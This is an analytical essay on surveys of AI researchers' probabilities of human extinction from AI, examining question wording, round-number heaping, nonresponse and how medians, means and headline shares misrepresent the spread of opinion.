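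This wording effect is about as large as the spread among the tournament's participants, whose 95th percentile forecast for extinction by AI was a few hundred thousand times the 5th. An effect of this size among experts could obscure their real disagreement.

The experiment introduced odds and examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. A percentage box may lead people to enter a small whole number when they mean "very unlikely". Examples such as the chance of a lightning strike give people something to compare extinction with, but may also pull their answers down towards the numbers in the examples. To separate these effects, the organisers would need four groups, one with and one without examples for each format. There is also no reason to assume that the lower answer is closer to the truth.

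Experts are probably less suggestible. Grace and colleagues think quantitative training might protect AI researchers to some extent. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, so a few examples would be unlikely to lower their answers drastically. Their survey did not test this.

It did compare three wordings of a question about extinction, which each respondent received at random.

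| Cause of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the average answer for loss of control was 3.2 points higher (about 2.7 standard errors), perhaps because spelling out how a catastrophe would happen makes it easier to imagine.

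Wording accounts for only 0.6 percent of the total variance in the answers, although one version of the question doubled the median. The variance is about 3 squared percentage points between the three versions and 557 within them.

Wording matters more for the timelines. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the average chance of automation within 20 years was 34.7 percent when the question asked about tasks and 12.3 percent when it asked about occupations. In a pool with equal numbers from each group, this difference would add (22.4/2)² = 125 squared percentage points to the variance. The variance within a group with mean M can't exceed M(100 − M), which averages 1,672 for the two groups. Wording therefore accounts for at least 125/(125 + 1,672), or 7 percent, of the total variance. Its share is probably a good deal larger, because the variance within a group reaches its maximum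 only if every answer is 0 or 100.

Such estimates require random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the extinction question to an audience at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5 percent, about three times the AI researchers' mean. The wording differed slightly, and the form offered ranges instead of a blank box. The audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and answered more than two years after the researchers did. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each difference.

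### Response error

Some of the spread in answers comes from mistakes. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, as if a milestone could be more likely to happen within 10 years than within 20. Others wrote a calendar year where the form asked for a number of years. The researchers removed or corrected these answers, which they could identify because they were impossible or obviously misplaced. But if someone misreads a question and writes 40 percent instead of 4, researchers can't distinguish the error from real disagreement.

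Similar medians across several questions don't rule out large errors in individual answers. AI Impacts defends the survey's extinction figures in its methods *FAQ* by pointing out that everyone answered two related questions, with four wordings used altogether, and that the medians were all 5 or 10 percent. This is good evidence that the median is stable but weak evidence that individual answers are, because the median would stay the same if half the respondents switched from 1 to 10 percent while the other half switched from 10 to 1.

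The means were less stable. One of the two questions asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 percent, compared with 14 to 19 percent when people from the same sample gave a single probability of extinction or disempowerment. Assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise the estimate, so the average may have been lower because people had to leave room for four other outcomes.

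### Estimating how much of the spread is real

To measure error in individual answers, researchers have to ask the same people again. In the simplest model, each recorded answer is a stable opinion plus a random error, and the errors on two occasions are independent. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels the opinion, so the average squared change is twice the error variance. Suppose a panel's answers have a variance of 400 squared points on both occasions, and the average squared change is 160. The error variance is then 80, a fifth of the total, and the remaining 320 is the variance of stable opinions. It is also the covariance between the two sets of answers, which is the average product of each person's two deviations from the mean.

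An expert's answers may depend on the wording of a question even if the expert always answers the same version the same way. One expert might always answer 20 percent to one version and 40 percent to another, while a colleague does the reverse. Comparing the average answers of two random groups, each shown a different version, misses this because the opposite reactions cancel out. Researchers can detect it by asking everyone twice and choosing the wording at random each time, so that some people see the same version twice and others see both.

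Suppose a survey asks a question in two wordings, and half of the answers come from each. The variance within each wording is 400, and the average answers to the two wordings are 10 points apart. The covariance between a person's two answers is 320 for people who see the same wording twice and 240 for people who see both. The variance of all the answers is then 425, which splits as follows.

| Source of spread | Calculation | Variance |
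|---|---|---|
| Opinions that hold under both wordings | covariance across versions | 240 |
| Individual reactions to the wording | 320 − 240 | 80 |
| Momentary error | 400 − 320 | 80 |
| Average effect of the wording | (10/2)² | 25 |

Only 56 percent of the recorded variance is then disagreement in the ordinary sense. Removing the rest lowers the standard deviation from 20.6 to 15.5 points.

Error can also change the number of peaks. If the members of Panel B held firm opinions of 30 and 70 percent but answered with random error that had a standard deviation of more than 20 points, a large survey would show a single peak, because the camps would be less than two standard deviations apart. Combining answers to two wordings of a question can create a peak for each wording, even if everyone shares the same view. An analyst looking for camps should therefore examine the answers to each wording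 separately.

The estimates depend on the errors being independent, which they often aren't. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, and people who always round to 10 percent make the same rounding error twice. Both make opinions look more stable than they are. Pre-filling the questionnaire with earlier answers, as the Delphi study of AI risks did, makes the problem worse. A long gap between the two occasions makes people less likely to remember their first answer, but it also gives them time to change their minds, and the calculation would count a real change of mind as error.

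The AI Impacts surveys contain part of this design, because each respondent answered both the question about five outcomes and one of the questions about extinction. The covariance between those answers would give a rough estimate of how much disagreement remains when the wording changes, although the two questions aren't about quite the same thing. Separating individual reactions to wording from momentary error would require asking some respondents the same question twice.

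## What AI researchers answered when asked about human extinction

The best documented catastrophe probabilities up to 2023 come from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. People usually quote a median of 5 percent from these surveys. The answers range from 0 to 100 percent, so the same median could come from a field with one broad range of opinion or from a field split between sceptical and frightened camps.

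### The surveys and their questions

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at two conferences in 2015 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | Authors at six venues in 2022 |
| People who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers to direct questions about extinction | Not asked | 311 | 2,637 |

The two conferences are NeurIPS and ICML, both machine learning conferences. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the paper on the first survey. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added four more venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors; 18,459 of those addresses worked. In a small pilot, offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone. Authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers, which makes the surveys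 easier to compare.

All three surveys asked people to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. The options were "extremely good" (for example, growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The question received 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

The worst option could include disasters much milder than extinction, so the researchers added more direct questions about extinction in 2022. In the general version, which about half of the respondents saw, people gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of the other two versions, one gave loss of control as the cause, and the other, used only in 2023, added a limit of 100 years.

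Even the direct questions don't isolate extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the stated probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments. Two people who both answer 20 percent may therefore disagree about what is likely to happen, if one has in mind everyone dying and the other has in mind people surviving but disempowered.

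### The distribution of the 2023 answers

The 1,321 answers to the general question have a median of 5 percent, a mean of 16.2 percent and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Kauk (2026) compared these answers with those of language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so at least one researcher in twenty, or about 66 people, answered zero or a number that rounds to it, and about as many answered 70 percent or more.

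Grace and colleagues give the width of the interquartile range, which is 19 points for the general question, but not the quartiles. The lower quartile can't be above the median of 5 percent, so the upper quartile must be between 19 and 24 percent. Since most people choose round numbers, the quartiles are almost certainly 1 and 20 percent. The same reasoning gives likely quartiles for the other versions of the question.

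| Version of the question | Median | Width of the interquartile range | Likely quartiles | Share answering 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 19 points | 1% and 20% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 10% | 29 points | 1% and 30% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 5% | 19.9 points | 0.1% and 20% | 41% |

If these quartiles are right, adding a deadline of 100 years left the median and the upper quartile unchanged but cut the lower quartile to a tenth of its value. That drop is less than one percentage point, so it hardly affects the mean or the standard deviation. On a logarithmic scale, though, it widens the range of the middle half of the answers from 1.3 powers of ten to 2.3. Sceptical researchers may therefore disagree with each other much more than the usual statistics show.

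The most worried respondents also gave a wide range of answers. Answers to the general question had quartiles of 1 and 20 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so the highest quarter must average somewhere between 40 and 54 percent. Many of these respondents consider a catastrophe about as likely as not, though they don't all expect one.

The question about five outcomes produced a much thinner tail, although people from the same sample answered it.

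| Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | Share of 2,704 respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 percent | 42% |
| At least 5 but less than 10 percent | 20% |
| At least 10 but less than 25 percent | About 28% |
| 25 percent or more | About 10% |

Only a tenth of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 25 percent or more, while about a quarter of those who answered the general question gave 20 percent or more. Some people must have looked very worried on one question and only moderately worried on the other, so who counts as part of a "pessimistic camp" would depend on which answer the analyst used.

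Answers to the two kinds of question also changed differently between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean probability fell from 14 to 9 percent. On the general extinction question, the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent, and the median and interquartile range stayed the same. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so that year's mean has a standard error of about 1.8 points, but a real drop of five points would probably have been visible. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the researchers had changed the order of some questions, and that could explain part of the difference.

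### Round numbers and zeros

Grace and colleagues don't report how many people chose each round number, but the published figures show that answers heaped strongly on round numbers. On the general question, at least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less, and 47 percent answered 10 or more. Only about 3 percent of the sample, or some 40 people, could therefore have answered between 5 and 10. If the answers between the median and the upper quartile had been spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 12 percent of the sample would have answered between 5 and 10. The five-outcome question in 2022 shows the same pattern, with at most about 2 percent of answers in that range.

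This calculation depends on whether the 47 percent gave *more than* 10 percent or *at least* 10 percent. Grace and colleagues use both descriptions, but the answers about loss of control show that "at least" must be correct. The median of those answers was exactly 10 percent, and it would have been higher if 51 percent of people had given more than 10 percent.

Heaping also explains how the median for one version of the question could be twice the median for another. The share of people answering 10 percent or more was 47 percent for the general version and 51 percent for the loss-of-control version. Almost nobody answered between 5 and 10 percent, so the median jumped from 5 to 10 percent once that share passed one half.

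In the 2023 answers about five outcomes, the median was 5 percent and only 42.2 percent of people gave less than that, so the cluster of answers at exactly 5 percent must include at least 7.8 percent of people. The true share is probably closer to 20 percent, which is the share of people who gave any answer from 5 up to 10 percent.

Answers of zero are harder to interpret. For the five-outcome question, 64 percent of people gave a nonzero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36 percent gave zero to the worst one. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0 and 1 percent mean tiny fractions of a percent. It notes that this would make no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. But it would affect the spread on a logarithmic scale, because a quarter of the answers to the general question are probably 1 percent or less.

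AI Impacts is less worried that people who answer 5 percent really mean something minuscule, because someone entering a one-in-a-million chance as a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that people who answer 5 percent could justify choosing 5 over 2 or 8.

### Charts of every answer

The most informative charts of these data show individual answers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) has a chart in which each respondent to the 2022 survey is a thin column, divided into five colours according to the probabilities they gave. The columns are ordered by the probability of an extremely bad outcome, and a second chart does the same for the 2016 survey. Between the two surveys, the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50 percent rose from 3 to 9 percent. The median was 5 percent both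 times, so it does not show this change.

In a chart sorted this way, people who gave the same answer form a flat step. Rounding would produce steps at 5, 10 and 20 percent. Two camps would produce a long low stretch, then a sudden rise to a second long stretch, with few columns of medium height in between.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues charted the answers of 800 randomly chosen respondents, one per column, this time ordered by overall optimism. Respondents with similar overall scores can give very different probabilities to the worst outcome, so this chart is less useful for finding a gap in those probabilities than for showing how individuals combine hopes and fears. Many respondents gave large probabilities to both good and bad outcomes.

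Kauk's chart shows the answers to the general extinction question on a logarithmic scale, with a box for the middle half and lines for the middle 90 percent. It puts all values up to 0.1 percent at the bottom of the axis, which keeps the zeros visible. The box can't show peaks, because it looks the same whether the answers inside it are evenly spread or gathered at its two ends.

### Whether the answers form two camps

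The answers have several peaks, since 5 and 10 percent are both far more common than the numbers between them. Because these are round numbers, the peaks are little evidence of how opinion is divided. With 1,321 answers, the dip test would reject a single peak if just 3 percent of people chose each of two round numbers, so it would almost certainly give a significant result here. Grace and colleagues report neither a test for the number of peaks nor a mixture model, and Kauk tests only whether the researchers' answers vary more than those of language models.

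A rough check is to use ranges wide enough that rounding has little effect. The table below uses the likely quartiles for the general question and divides the share of people in each range by the range's width. People exactly on a boundary are split between the two ranges.

| Range of answers | Share of people | Share per percentage point | Share per power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 percent | 25% | 25% | Undefined |
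| 1 to 5 percent | 25% | 6.3% | 36% |
| 5 to 20 percent | 25% | 1.7% | 42% |
| 20 to 70 percent | 20% | 0.4% | 37% |
| 70 to 100 percent | 5% | 0.2% | 32% |

On a scale of percentage points, the answers are most concentrated near zero and become steadily rarer at higher probabilities. On a logarithmic scale, they are spread almost evenly from 1 to 100 percent. Neither column shows a dip between a sceptical camp and a worried one. The ranges are wide, so the table could hide a smaller division, such as a cluster around 50 percent with few people at 35. But about 42 percent of respondents answered between 10 and 70 percent, and a field with two opposed camps would have far fewer people in the middle. About half of these people answered between 10 and 20 percent, meaning they considered a catastrophe unlikely but a real possibility.

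The people who answered zero might be a small, distinct group, or they might be at the low end of the same range of opinion as everyone else and have rounded down. Their answers to other questions, which are public, could help to distinguish the two. For example, the survey included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may do what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the 1,322 people who rated it, 5 percent said it was not a real problem and 9 percent said it was not an important one. If most of those who answered zero on extinction gave one of those answers, and people who answered 1 or 2 percent did not, that would be good evidence of a distinct group.

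Answers to the five-outcome question are the strongest evidence that researchers do not split into two camps. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents were net optimists, who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of net pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

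Optimists who gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance therefore make up 0.68 × 0.48, or about 33 percent, of all respondents. Since 58 percent of all respondents gave it at least that chance, more than half of that group expect AI to turn out well, and calling the group a pessimistic camp would be misleading.

This evidence is limited because 5 percent is a low threshold and a form with five boxes may encourage people to put some probability in each. About half of the optimists gave the worst outcome a probability below 5 percent, so a group that dismisses the risk could still exist among them. Among the other respondents, about 78 percent gave it at least 5 percent, so overall outlook and fear of catastrophe are clearly related. But the relation looks more like a tendency across the whole field than a division between two groups.

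### Researchers who did not respond

About 85 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 did not take part, and we can learn very little from the survey about the field as a whole without some assumption about their opinions. Among those who did respond, 47 percent gave an answer of 10 percent or more on the general question. The share for everyone invited would be about 7 percent if none of the nonparticipants would have given such an answer, and 92 percent if all of them would have.

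In January 2024, *Scientific American* reported complaints from AI researchers that the survey leaned towards alarm, and pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations connected with effective altruism. AI Impacts replies in its methodology FAQ that such funding is easy to find, so it has little reason to please its funders, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to make the sample more representative. Critics can also check the wording for bias themselves, since the questionnaire and data are published. It is harder to tell whether worried researchers were more likely to respond.

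AI Impacts has several reasons to doubt that researchers' views on extinction affected who responded to its surveys. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Another 492 people opened it and left without answering, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. The completion rate is weaker evidence for 2022, when only 73 percent finished.

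Grace and colleagues also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Industry and academic researchers had the same median on extinction, so correcting for the shortage of industry researchers would change little. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond but had a median of 10 percent, so including more of them would raise the estimates. These comparisons can't show whether people who ignored the invitation because the subject seemed silly held different opinions from otherwise similar people who responded.

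Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction probability of 5 percent, the same as the whole sample. Only 10.3 percent had thought a great deal about the subject. These figures are AI Impacts' best argument that enthusiasts for AI safety can't be responsible for the median, although they don't rule out that sceptics chose not to respond.

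The median is stable partly because many respondents answered exactly 5 percent. AI Impacts calculates that the median would not change even if the least concerned 5 percent had dropped out and another 5 percent had skipped the question. But far more people than that never responded. On the five-outcome question, 58 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5 percent. If fewer than 49 percent of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 percent. A nine-point difference between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible.

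The share of researchers who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5 percent fell slightly with experience, from 54 percent among those with at least five years in their current field to 51 percent among those with ten and 48 percent among those with twenty. The median of the most experienced group must therefore be below 5 percent. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond than others, but 59 percent of those who did gave at least 5 percent, so seniority wasn't consistently associated with higher or lower estimates.

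On the extinction questions, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues' comparison on the five-outcome question exaggerates how much interest in the subject matters. They report that 71 percent of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot gave the worst outcome more than 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of the 621 who had thought little. Those figures can hardly be right, because they add up to about 1,000 people, and only about 1,020 of all 2,704 respondents gave the worst outcome at least 10 percent. That would leave almost nobody in the rest of the sample who did.

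In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey why they had done so. Only 12 replied, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. People with these objections are probably less worried about extinction than average, so their absence would raise the survey's estimates. But 12 replies are too few to determine how common they are, since a 95 percent confidence interval for their share runs from about 2 to 48 percent.

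Language models' answers can't replace those of the missing researchers, because they would make the field look far more united than it is. Kauk put the general question to 241 models and found a median answer of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers'. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations, so they may partly be repeating published results.

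### Researchers who will not give a number

Some people decline to estimate the probability of extinction because they think no number would be meaningful. Counting them as having answered zero or 50 percent would misrepresent their view.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a probability can be based on past events of the same kind or on a well-tested theory, and that neither is available for extinction by AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and nobody can verify their skill at judging events that are unique or extremely rare. On this view, a government should not treat the 5 percent estimate as a measurement of the risk, however many researchers contributed to it.

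AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but considers them useful because they show that many researchers do not share the assumption that AI is safe, and because policymakers have to act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. Both positions are compatible with using the survey as a record of opinion. Someone who answers 60 percent is almost certainly more worried than someone who answers 1 percent, even if neither can justify the exact number. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters more for fine distinctions, such as whether the typical answer is 5 or 10 percent.

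The survey gives little idea of how many researchers share their view. Respondents had to answer the five-outcome question to continue, so anyone who objected to it had to enter numbers or leave. They could skip the extinction question, but 2,637 people gave a usable answer to it and about 2,650 finished the survey, so very few can have left it blank. People who object to such estimates may have ignored the invitation or typed a number anyway. Some may have answered 50 percent, since people sometimes use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999.

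A future survey could offer "I don't think a meaningful estimate is possible" as an answer and report how many people chose it. If a fifth of respondents chose it and the rest answered in the same proportions as in 2023, the share of all respondents giving a probability of at least 10 percent on the general question would fall from 47 to about 38 percent. The share giving less than 10 percent would fall from 53 to about 42 percent, so neither group would be a majority.

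## How medians, means and headline figures misstate the answers

AI Impacts ran its survey for the fourth time in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. On the general question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The median alone would suggest that the field became twice as worried in a little over a year. The mean gives the better impression here, that worry changed little, though it has problems of its own.

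According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers collected these answers by emailing 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, compared with 15 percent in the previous round, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. They think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

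### Why the median doubled

Answers cluster at 5 and 10 percent, which is why the 2023 median for loss of control was twice the median for the general question. The clustering also explains why the general median doubled between the two surveys. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent on the general question, so a small shift in answers was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

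Suppose 101 people answer a question. 51 say 5 percent or less, 3 say between 5 and 10 percent, and 47 say 10 percent or more. The median is 5 percent. If four of the people who said 5 percent had said 10 instead, 51 people would be at 10 percent or more, and the median would be 10 percent. The mean would rise by 4 × 5/101, or about 0.2 percentage points.

The published shares fit this explanation. Portfolio.hu reports them for all three versions of the question combined, which 1,489 people answered in 2024. For a rough comparison, the 2023 answers can be combined in the same way, with each version weighted by the number of people who saw it.

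| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% | Up 100 percent |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% | Up 13 percent |
| Mean, all three versions | 16.6% | 18.2% | Up 10 percent |
| Share giving at least 10 percent, all three versions | About 46.5% | 51% | Up about 4.5 points |

About one respondent in 22 crossed the 10 percent mark. The mean rose by more than it would have if these respondents had only moved from 5 to 10 percent, so some people must also have given higher answers further up the scale.

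Without heaping, the median would have risen by an estimated 30 percent rather than 100. In 2023, the answers between 1 and 100 percent were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with roughly 40 percent of respondents in each power of ten. A shift of 4.5 percent of respondents therefore corresponds to about 4.5/40 = 0.11 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.3.

Sampling error makes the doubling even less impressive. With 1,321 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the median runs from about the 47th to the 53rd percentile of the answers. With about 745, the likely number for the general question in 2024 if half of the respondents saw it again, it runs from the 46th to the 54th. In both years that range stretches roughly from the heap at 5 percent to the heap at 10, so we can't tell from either survey which of the two is the field's median.

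The small rise is probably real. The increase in the share giving at least 10 percent is nearly three standard errors, assuming the versions reached people in the same proportions as before, and the increase in the general question's mean is about two standard errors. But the two rounds surveyed different people, and a lower response rate leaves more room for worried researchers to be overrepresented. Differences in who chose to answer could easily produce a change of four or five points.

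Quartiles jump for the same reason. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent. The upper quartile for the general question in 2023 was probably 20 percent. In 2024, 26 percent of respondents answered 25 percent or more, so the upper quartile would have been about 20 again if just two respondents in a hundred had answered 20 instead of 25.

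### What the median leaves out

A median of 5 percent is compatible with any mean from 2.5 to 52.5 percent. The mean would be lowest if half the experts said 0 and half said 5, and highest if half said 5 and half said 100. A reader who sees only the median can't tell whether all the experts consider the danger slight or half of them are certain of disaster.

Relying on the median can lead to bad decisions. If 51 of 101 engineers are sure a bridge is safe and 50 are sure it will collapse, their median probability of collapse is zero, but nobody should drive across it.

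Medians also can't be added. In the 2016 survey, each respondent divided 100 percent among five possible outcomes of advanced AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports median answers of 20 percent for extremely good, 25 for on balance good, 20 for neutral, 10 for on balance bad and 5 for extremely bad. These sum to 80 percent rather than 100 because the medians come from different people and each can lie below the corresponding mean. The five means must sum to 100.

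### The mean and the most worried respondents

In 2023, the top 5 percent of answers to the general question were 70 percent or higher. The roughly 66 people who gave those answers therefore contributed at least 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 of the 16.2 percentage points in the mean, more than a fifth of it. The less worried half of the sample all answered 5 percent or less and contributed at most 2.5 points.

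With 1,321 respondents, one person who changes their answer from 5 to 100 percent raises the mean by 0.07 percentage points. Just 29 such changes would raise it from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. A newspaper report that "researchers put the risk at 16 percent" would also describe the typical researcher poorly, since 53 percent of respondents answered below 10 percent.

The mean's sensitivity to high answers can be an advantage for someone who has to act. If a government trusts every respondent equally, the mean is the probability to use for calculating expected losses, because it counts the people who foresee disaster in proportion to their number and their confidence. But some of the highest answers may be careless, and the mean gives a careless answer of 100% the same weight as a considered one.

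A trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops a fixed share of the answers from each end and averages the rest. Dropping the lowest and highest 5 percent of the 2023 answers would remove between 3.5 and 5 of the mean's 16.2 points, so the mean of the remaining 90 percent must lie between 12.4 and 14.1. A trimmed mean doesn't jump between heaps as the median does, and a handful of extreme answers can't distort it, but few readers know what it is.

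### Shares above a round number

Newspapers and campaigners often quote the share of experts above some threshold. That share depends on whether people at exactly the threshold count, and the usual thresholds are the answers respondents give most often. In 2023, on the question about five outcomes, 58 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and probably close to 20 percent gave it exactly 5 percent. Both "most researchers see at least a 5 percent chance" and "most researchers see a 5 percent chance or less" were therefore true.

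AI Impacts used the first kind of wording in its summary of that survey, saying that median respondents put "5% or more" on extinction or a similar outcome. It added that between a third and a half of participants gave 10 percent or more. Grace and colleagues give this range as 37.8 to 51.4 percent, depending on the question. The extra figure helps because it shows that many participants were well above the median.

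Hanania makes a common mistake with the 2024 answers when he writes that a quarter of researchers put the odds of a catastrophe above the upper quartile of 25 percent. The published figure of 26 percent includes everyone who answered exactly 25 percent, so the share who gave a higher answer must be smaller. The lower quartile is 1 percent, so at least three quarters of respondents answered 1 percent or more, and at least three quarters answered 25 percent or less. Most of them seem to agree that a catastrophe is unlikely but far from impossible, so Hanania goes too far when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

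Writers can get very different numbers from one survey by choosing among these summaries. All three of the following used the 2023 round.

- Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* used a median. The article describes AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But the question also covered disempowerment, and when it named loss of control as the cause, the median was 10 percent.
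- *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) used a mean, 14.4 percent within 100 years, and called it extinction risk. It does mention that individual estimates run from almost zero to near certainty.
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) used a share. It reports that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, and correctly adds that the question assumed machines able to outperform humans at every task.

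The last of these describes the question most carefully, but uses the figure to support a claim of "broad consensus" about the threat from misaligned AI. The question wasn't about misalignment, and if 38 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, 62 percent gave a lower one. Although the survey is decent evidence of widespread concern in the field, it is poor evidence of a consensus about how large the danger is.

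### Who was asked

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The upper quartile of the AI researchers' answers from December 2024 was also 25 percent.

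The gap is unsurprising because people who think the danger is negligible rarely lead the effort to prevent it. The lowest answer at the summit was 5 percent, while at least half of the respondents in the 2023 researchers' survey answered 5 percent or less.

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, doesn't show this contrast. It is 24.2 percentage points for the leaders' answers and 23.0 for the researchers' answers from 2023, so the two groups look about equally divided. But the middle half of the leaders answered between 14 and 50 percent, a range of less than fourfold, while the middle half of the researchers probably answered between 1 and 20 percent, a twentyfold range. The leaders disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but nearly all of them treat it as a serious possibility, whereas the researchers also disagree about whether it is one.

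The summit's mean also depends heavily on a few people. Nine of the 59 respondents answered 70 percent or more, and their answers account for at least 10.7 of the mean's 34 percentage points. The figure also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so it can't show that one attendee put extinction below 10 percent but thought disempowerment quite likely.

Audiences can be even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the median answer at Harvard was in the 40 to 60 percent range. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which could have led people to imagine AI development without intervention, while the original question leaves open whether anyone intervenes. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay points out that some low forecasts probably assume governments will step in, so it would be a mistake to cite them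 against regulation.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and it states the assumptions in its questions more fully. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a wave from May and June 2026, in which the panel made forecasts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10 percent of the people alive. The panel gave one set of forecasts for a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

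| Median expert forecast of such a catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

An accurate headline about the same experts and the same century could therefore use either 2 percent or 10 percent. The institute says in its heading that rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which is true for two of the three dates.

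That fivefold increase is a ratio of two medians, so it may differ from the increase a typical expert expects. Suppose three experts raise their forecasts from 0.5 to 10 percent, from 2 to 5 percent and from 8 to 16 percent. The median forecast rises fivefold, from 2 to 10 percent, but the individual increases are 20-fold, 2.5-fold and twofold, so the median increase is only 2.5-fold. The institute avoided this problem when it calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk. It worked out the share for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67 percent with rapid progress and about 30 percent with slow progress.

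The write-up summarizes the catastrophe forecasts by their medians, which leave out both the uncertainty within individual experts and the disagreement between them. An earlier paper on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that each accounts for about half of the total variation across all the panel's questions.

*Introducing LEAP*, which announced the project, originally gave 23 percent as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. Someone who confidently expects that share to be 23 percent may be almost certain that more of the panel will choose another scenario. After a critic objected, the institute corrected both the announcement and the report.

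### Language models that agree with each other

Kauk's study of language models shows that a shared median can be weak evidence that two groups agree. In November 2026, Kauk put the general extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at each of its settings, giving a probability, a 90 percent interval and a short explanation. The median probability was 10 percent, the same as the researchers' median from December 2024.

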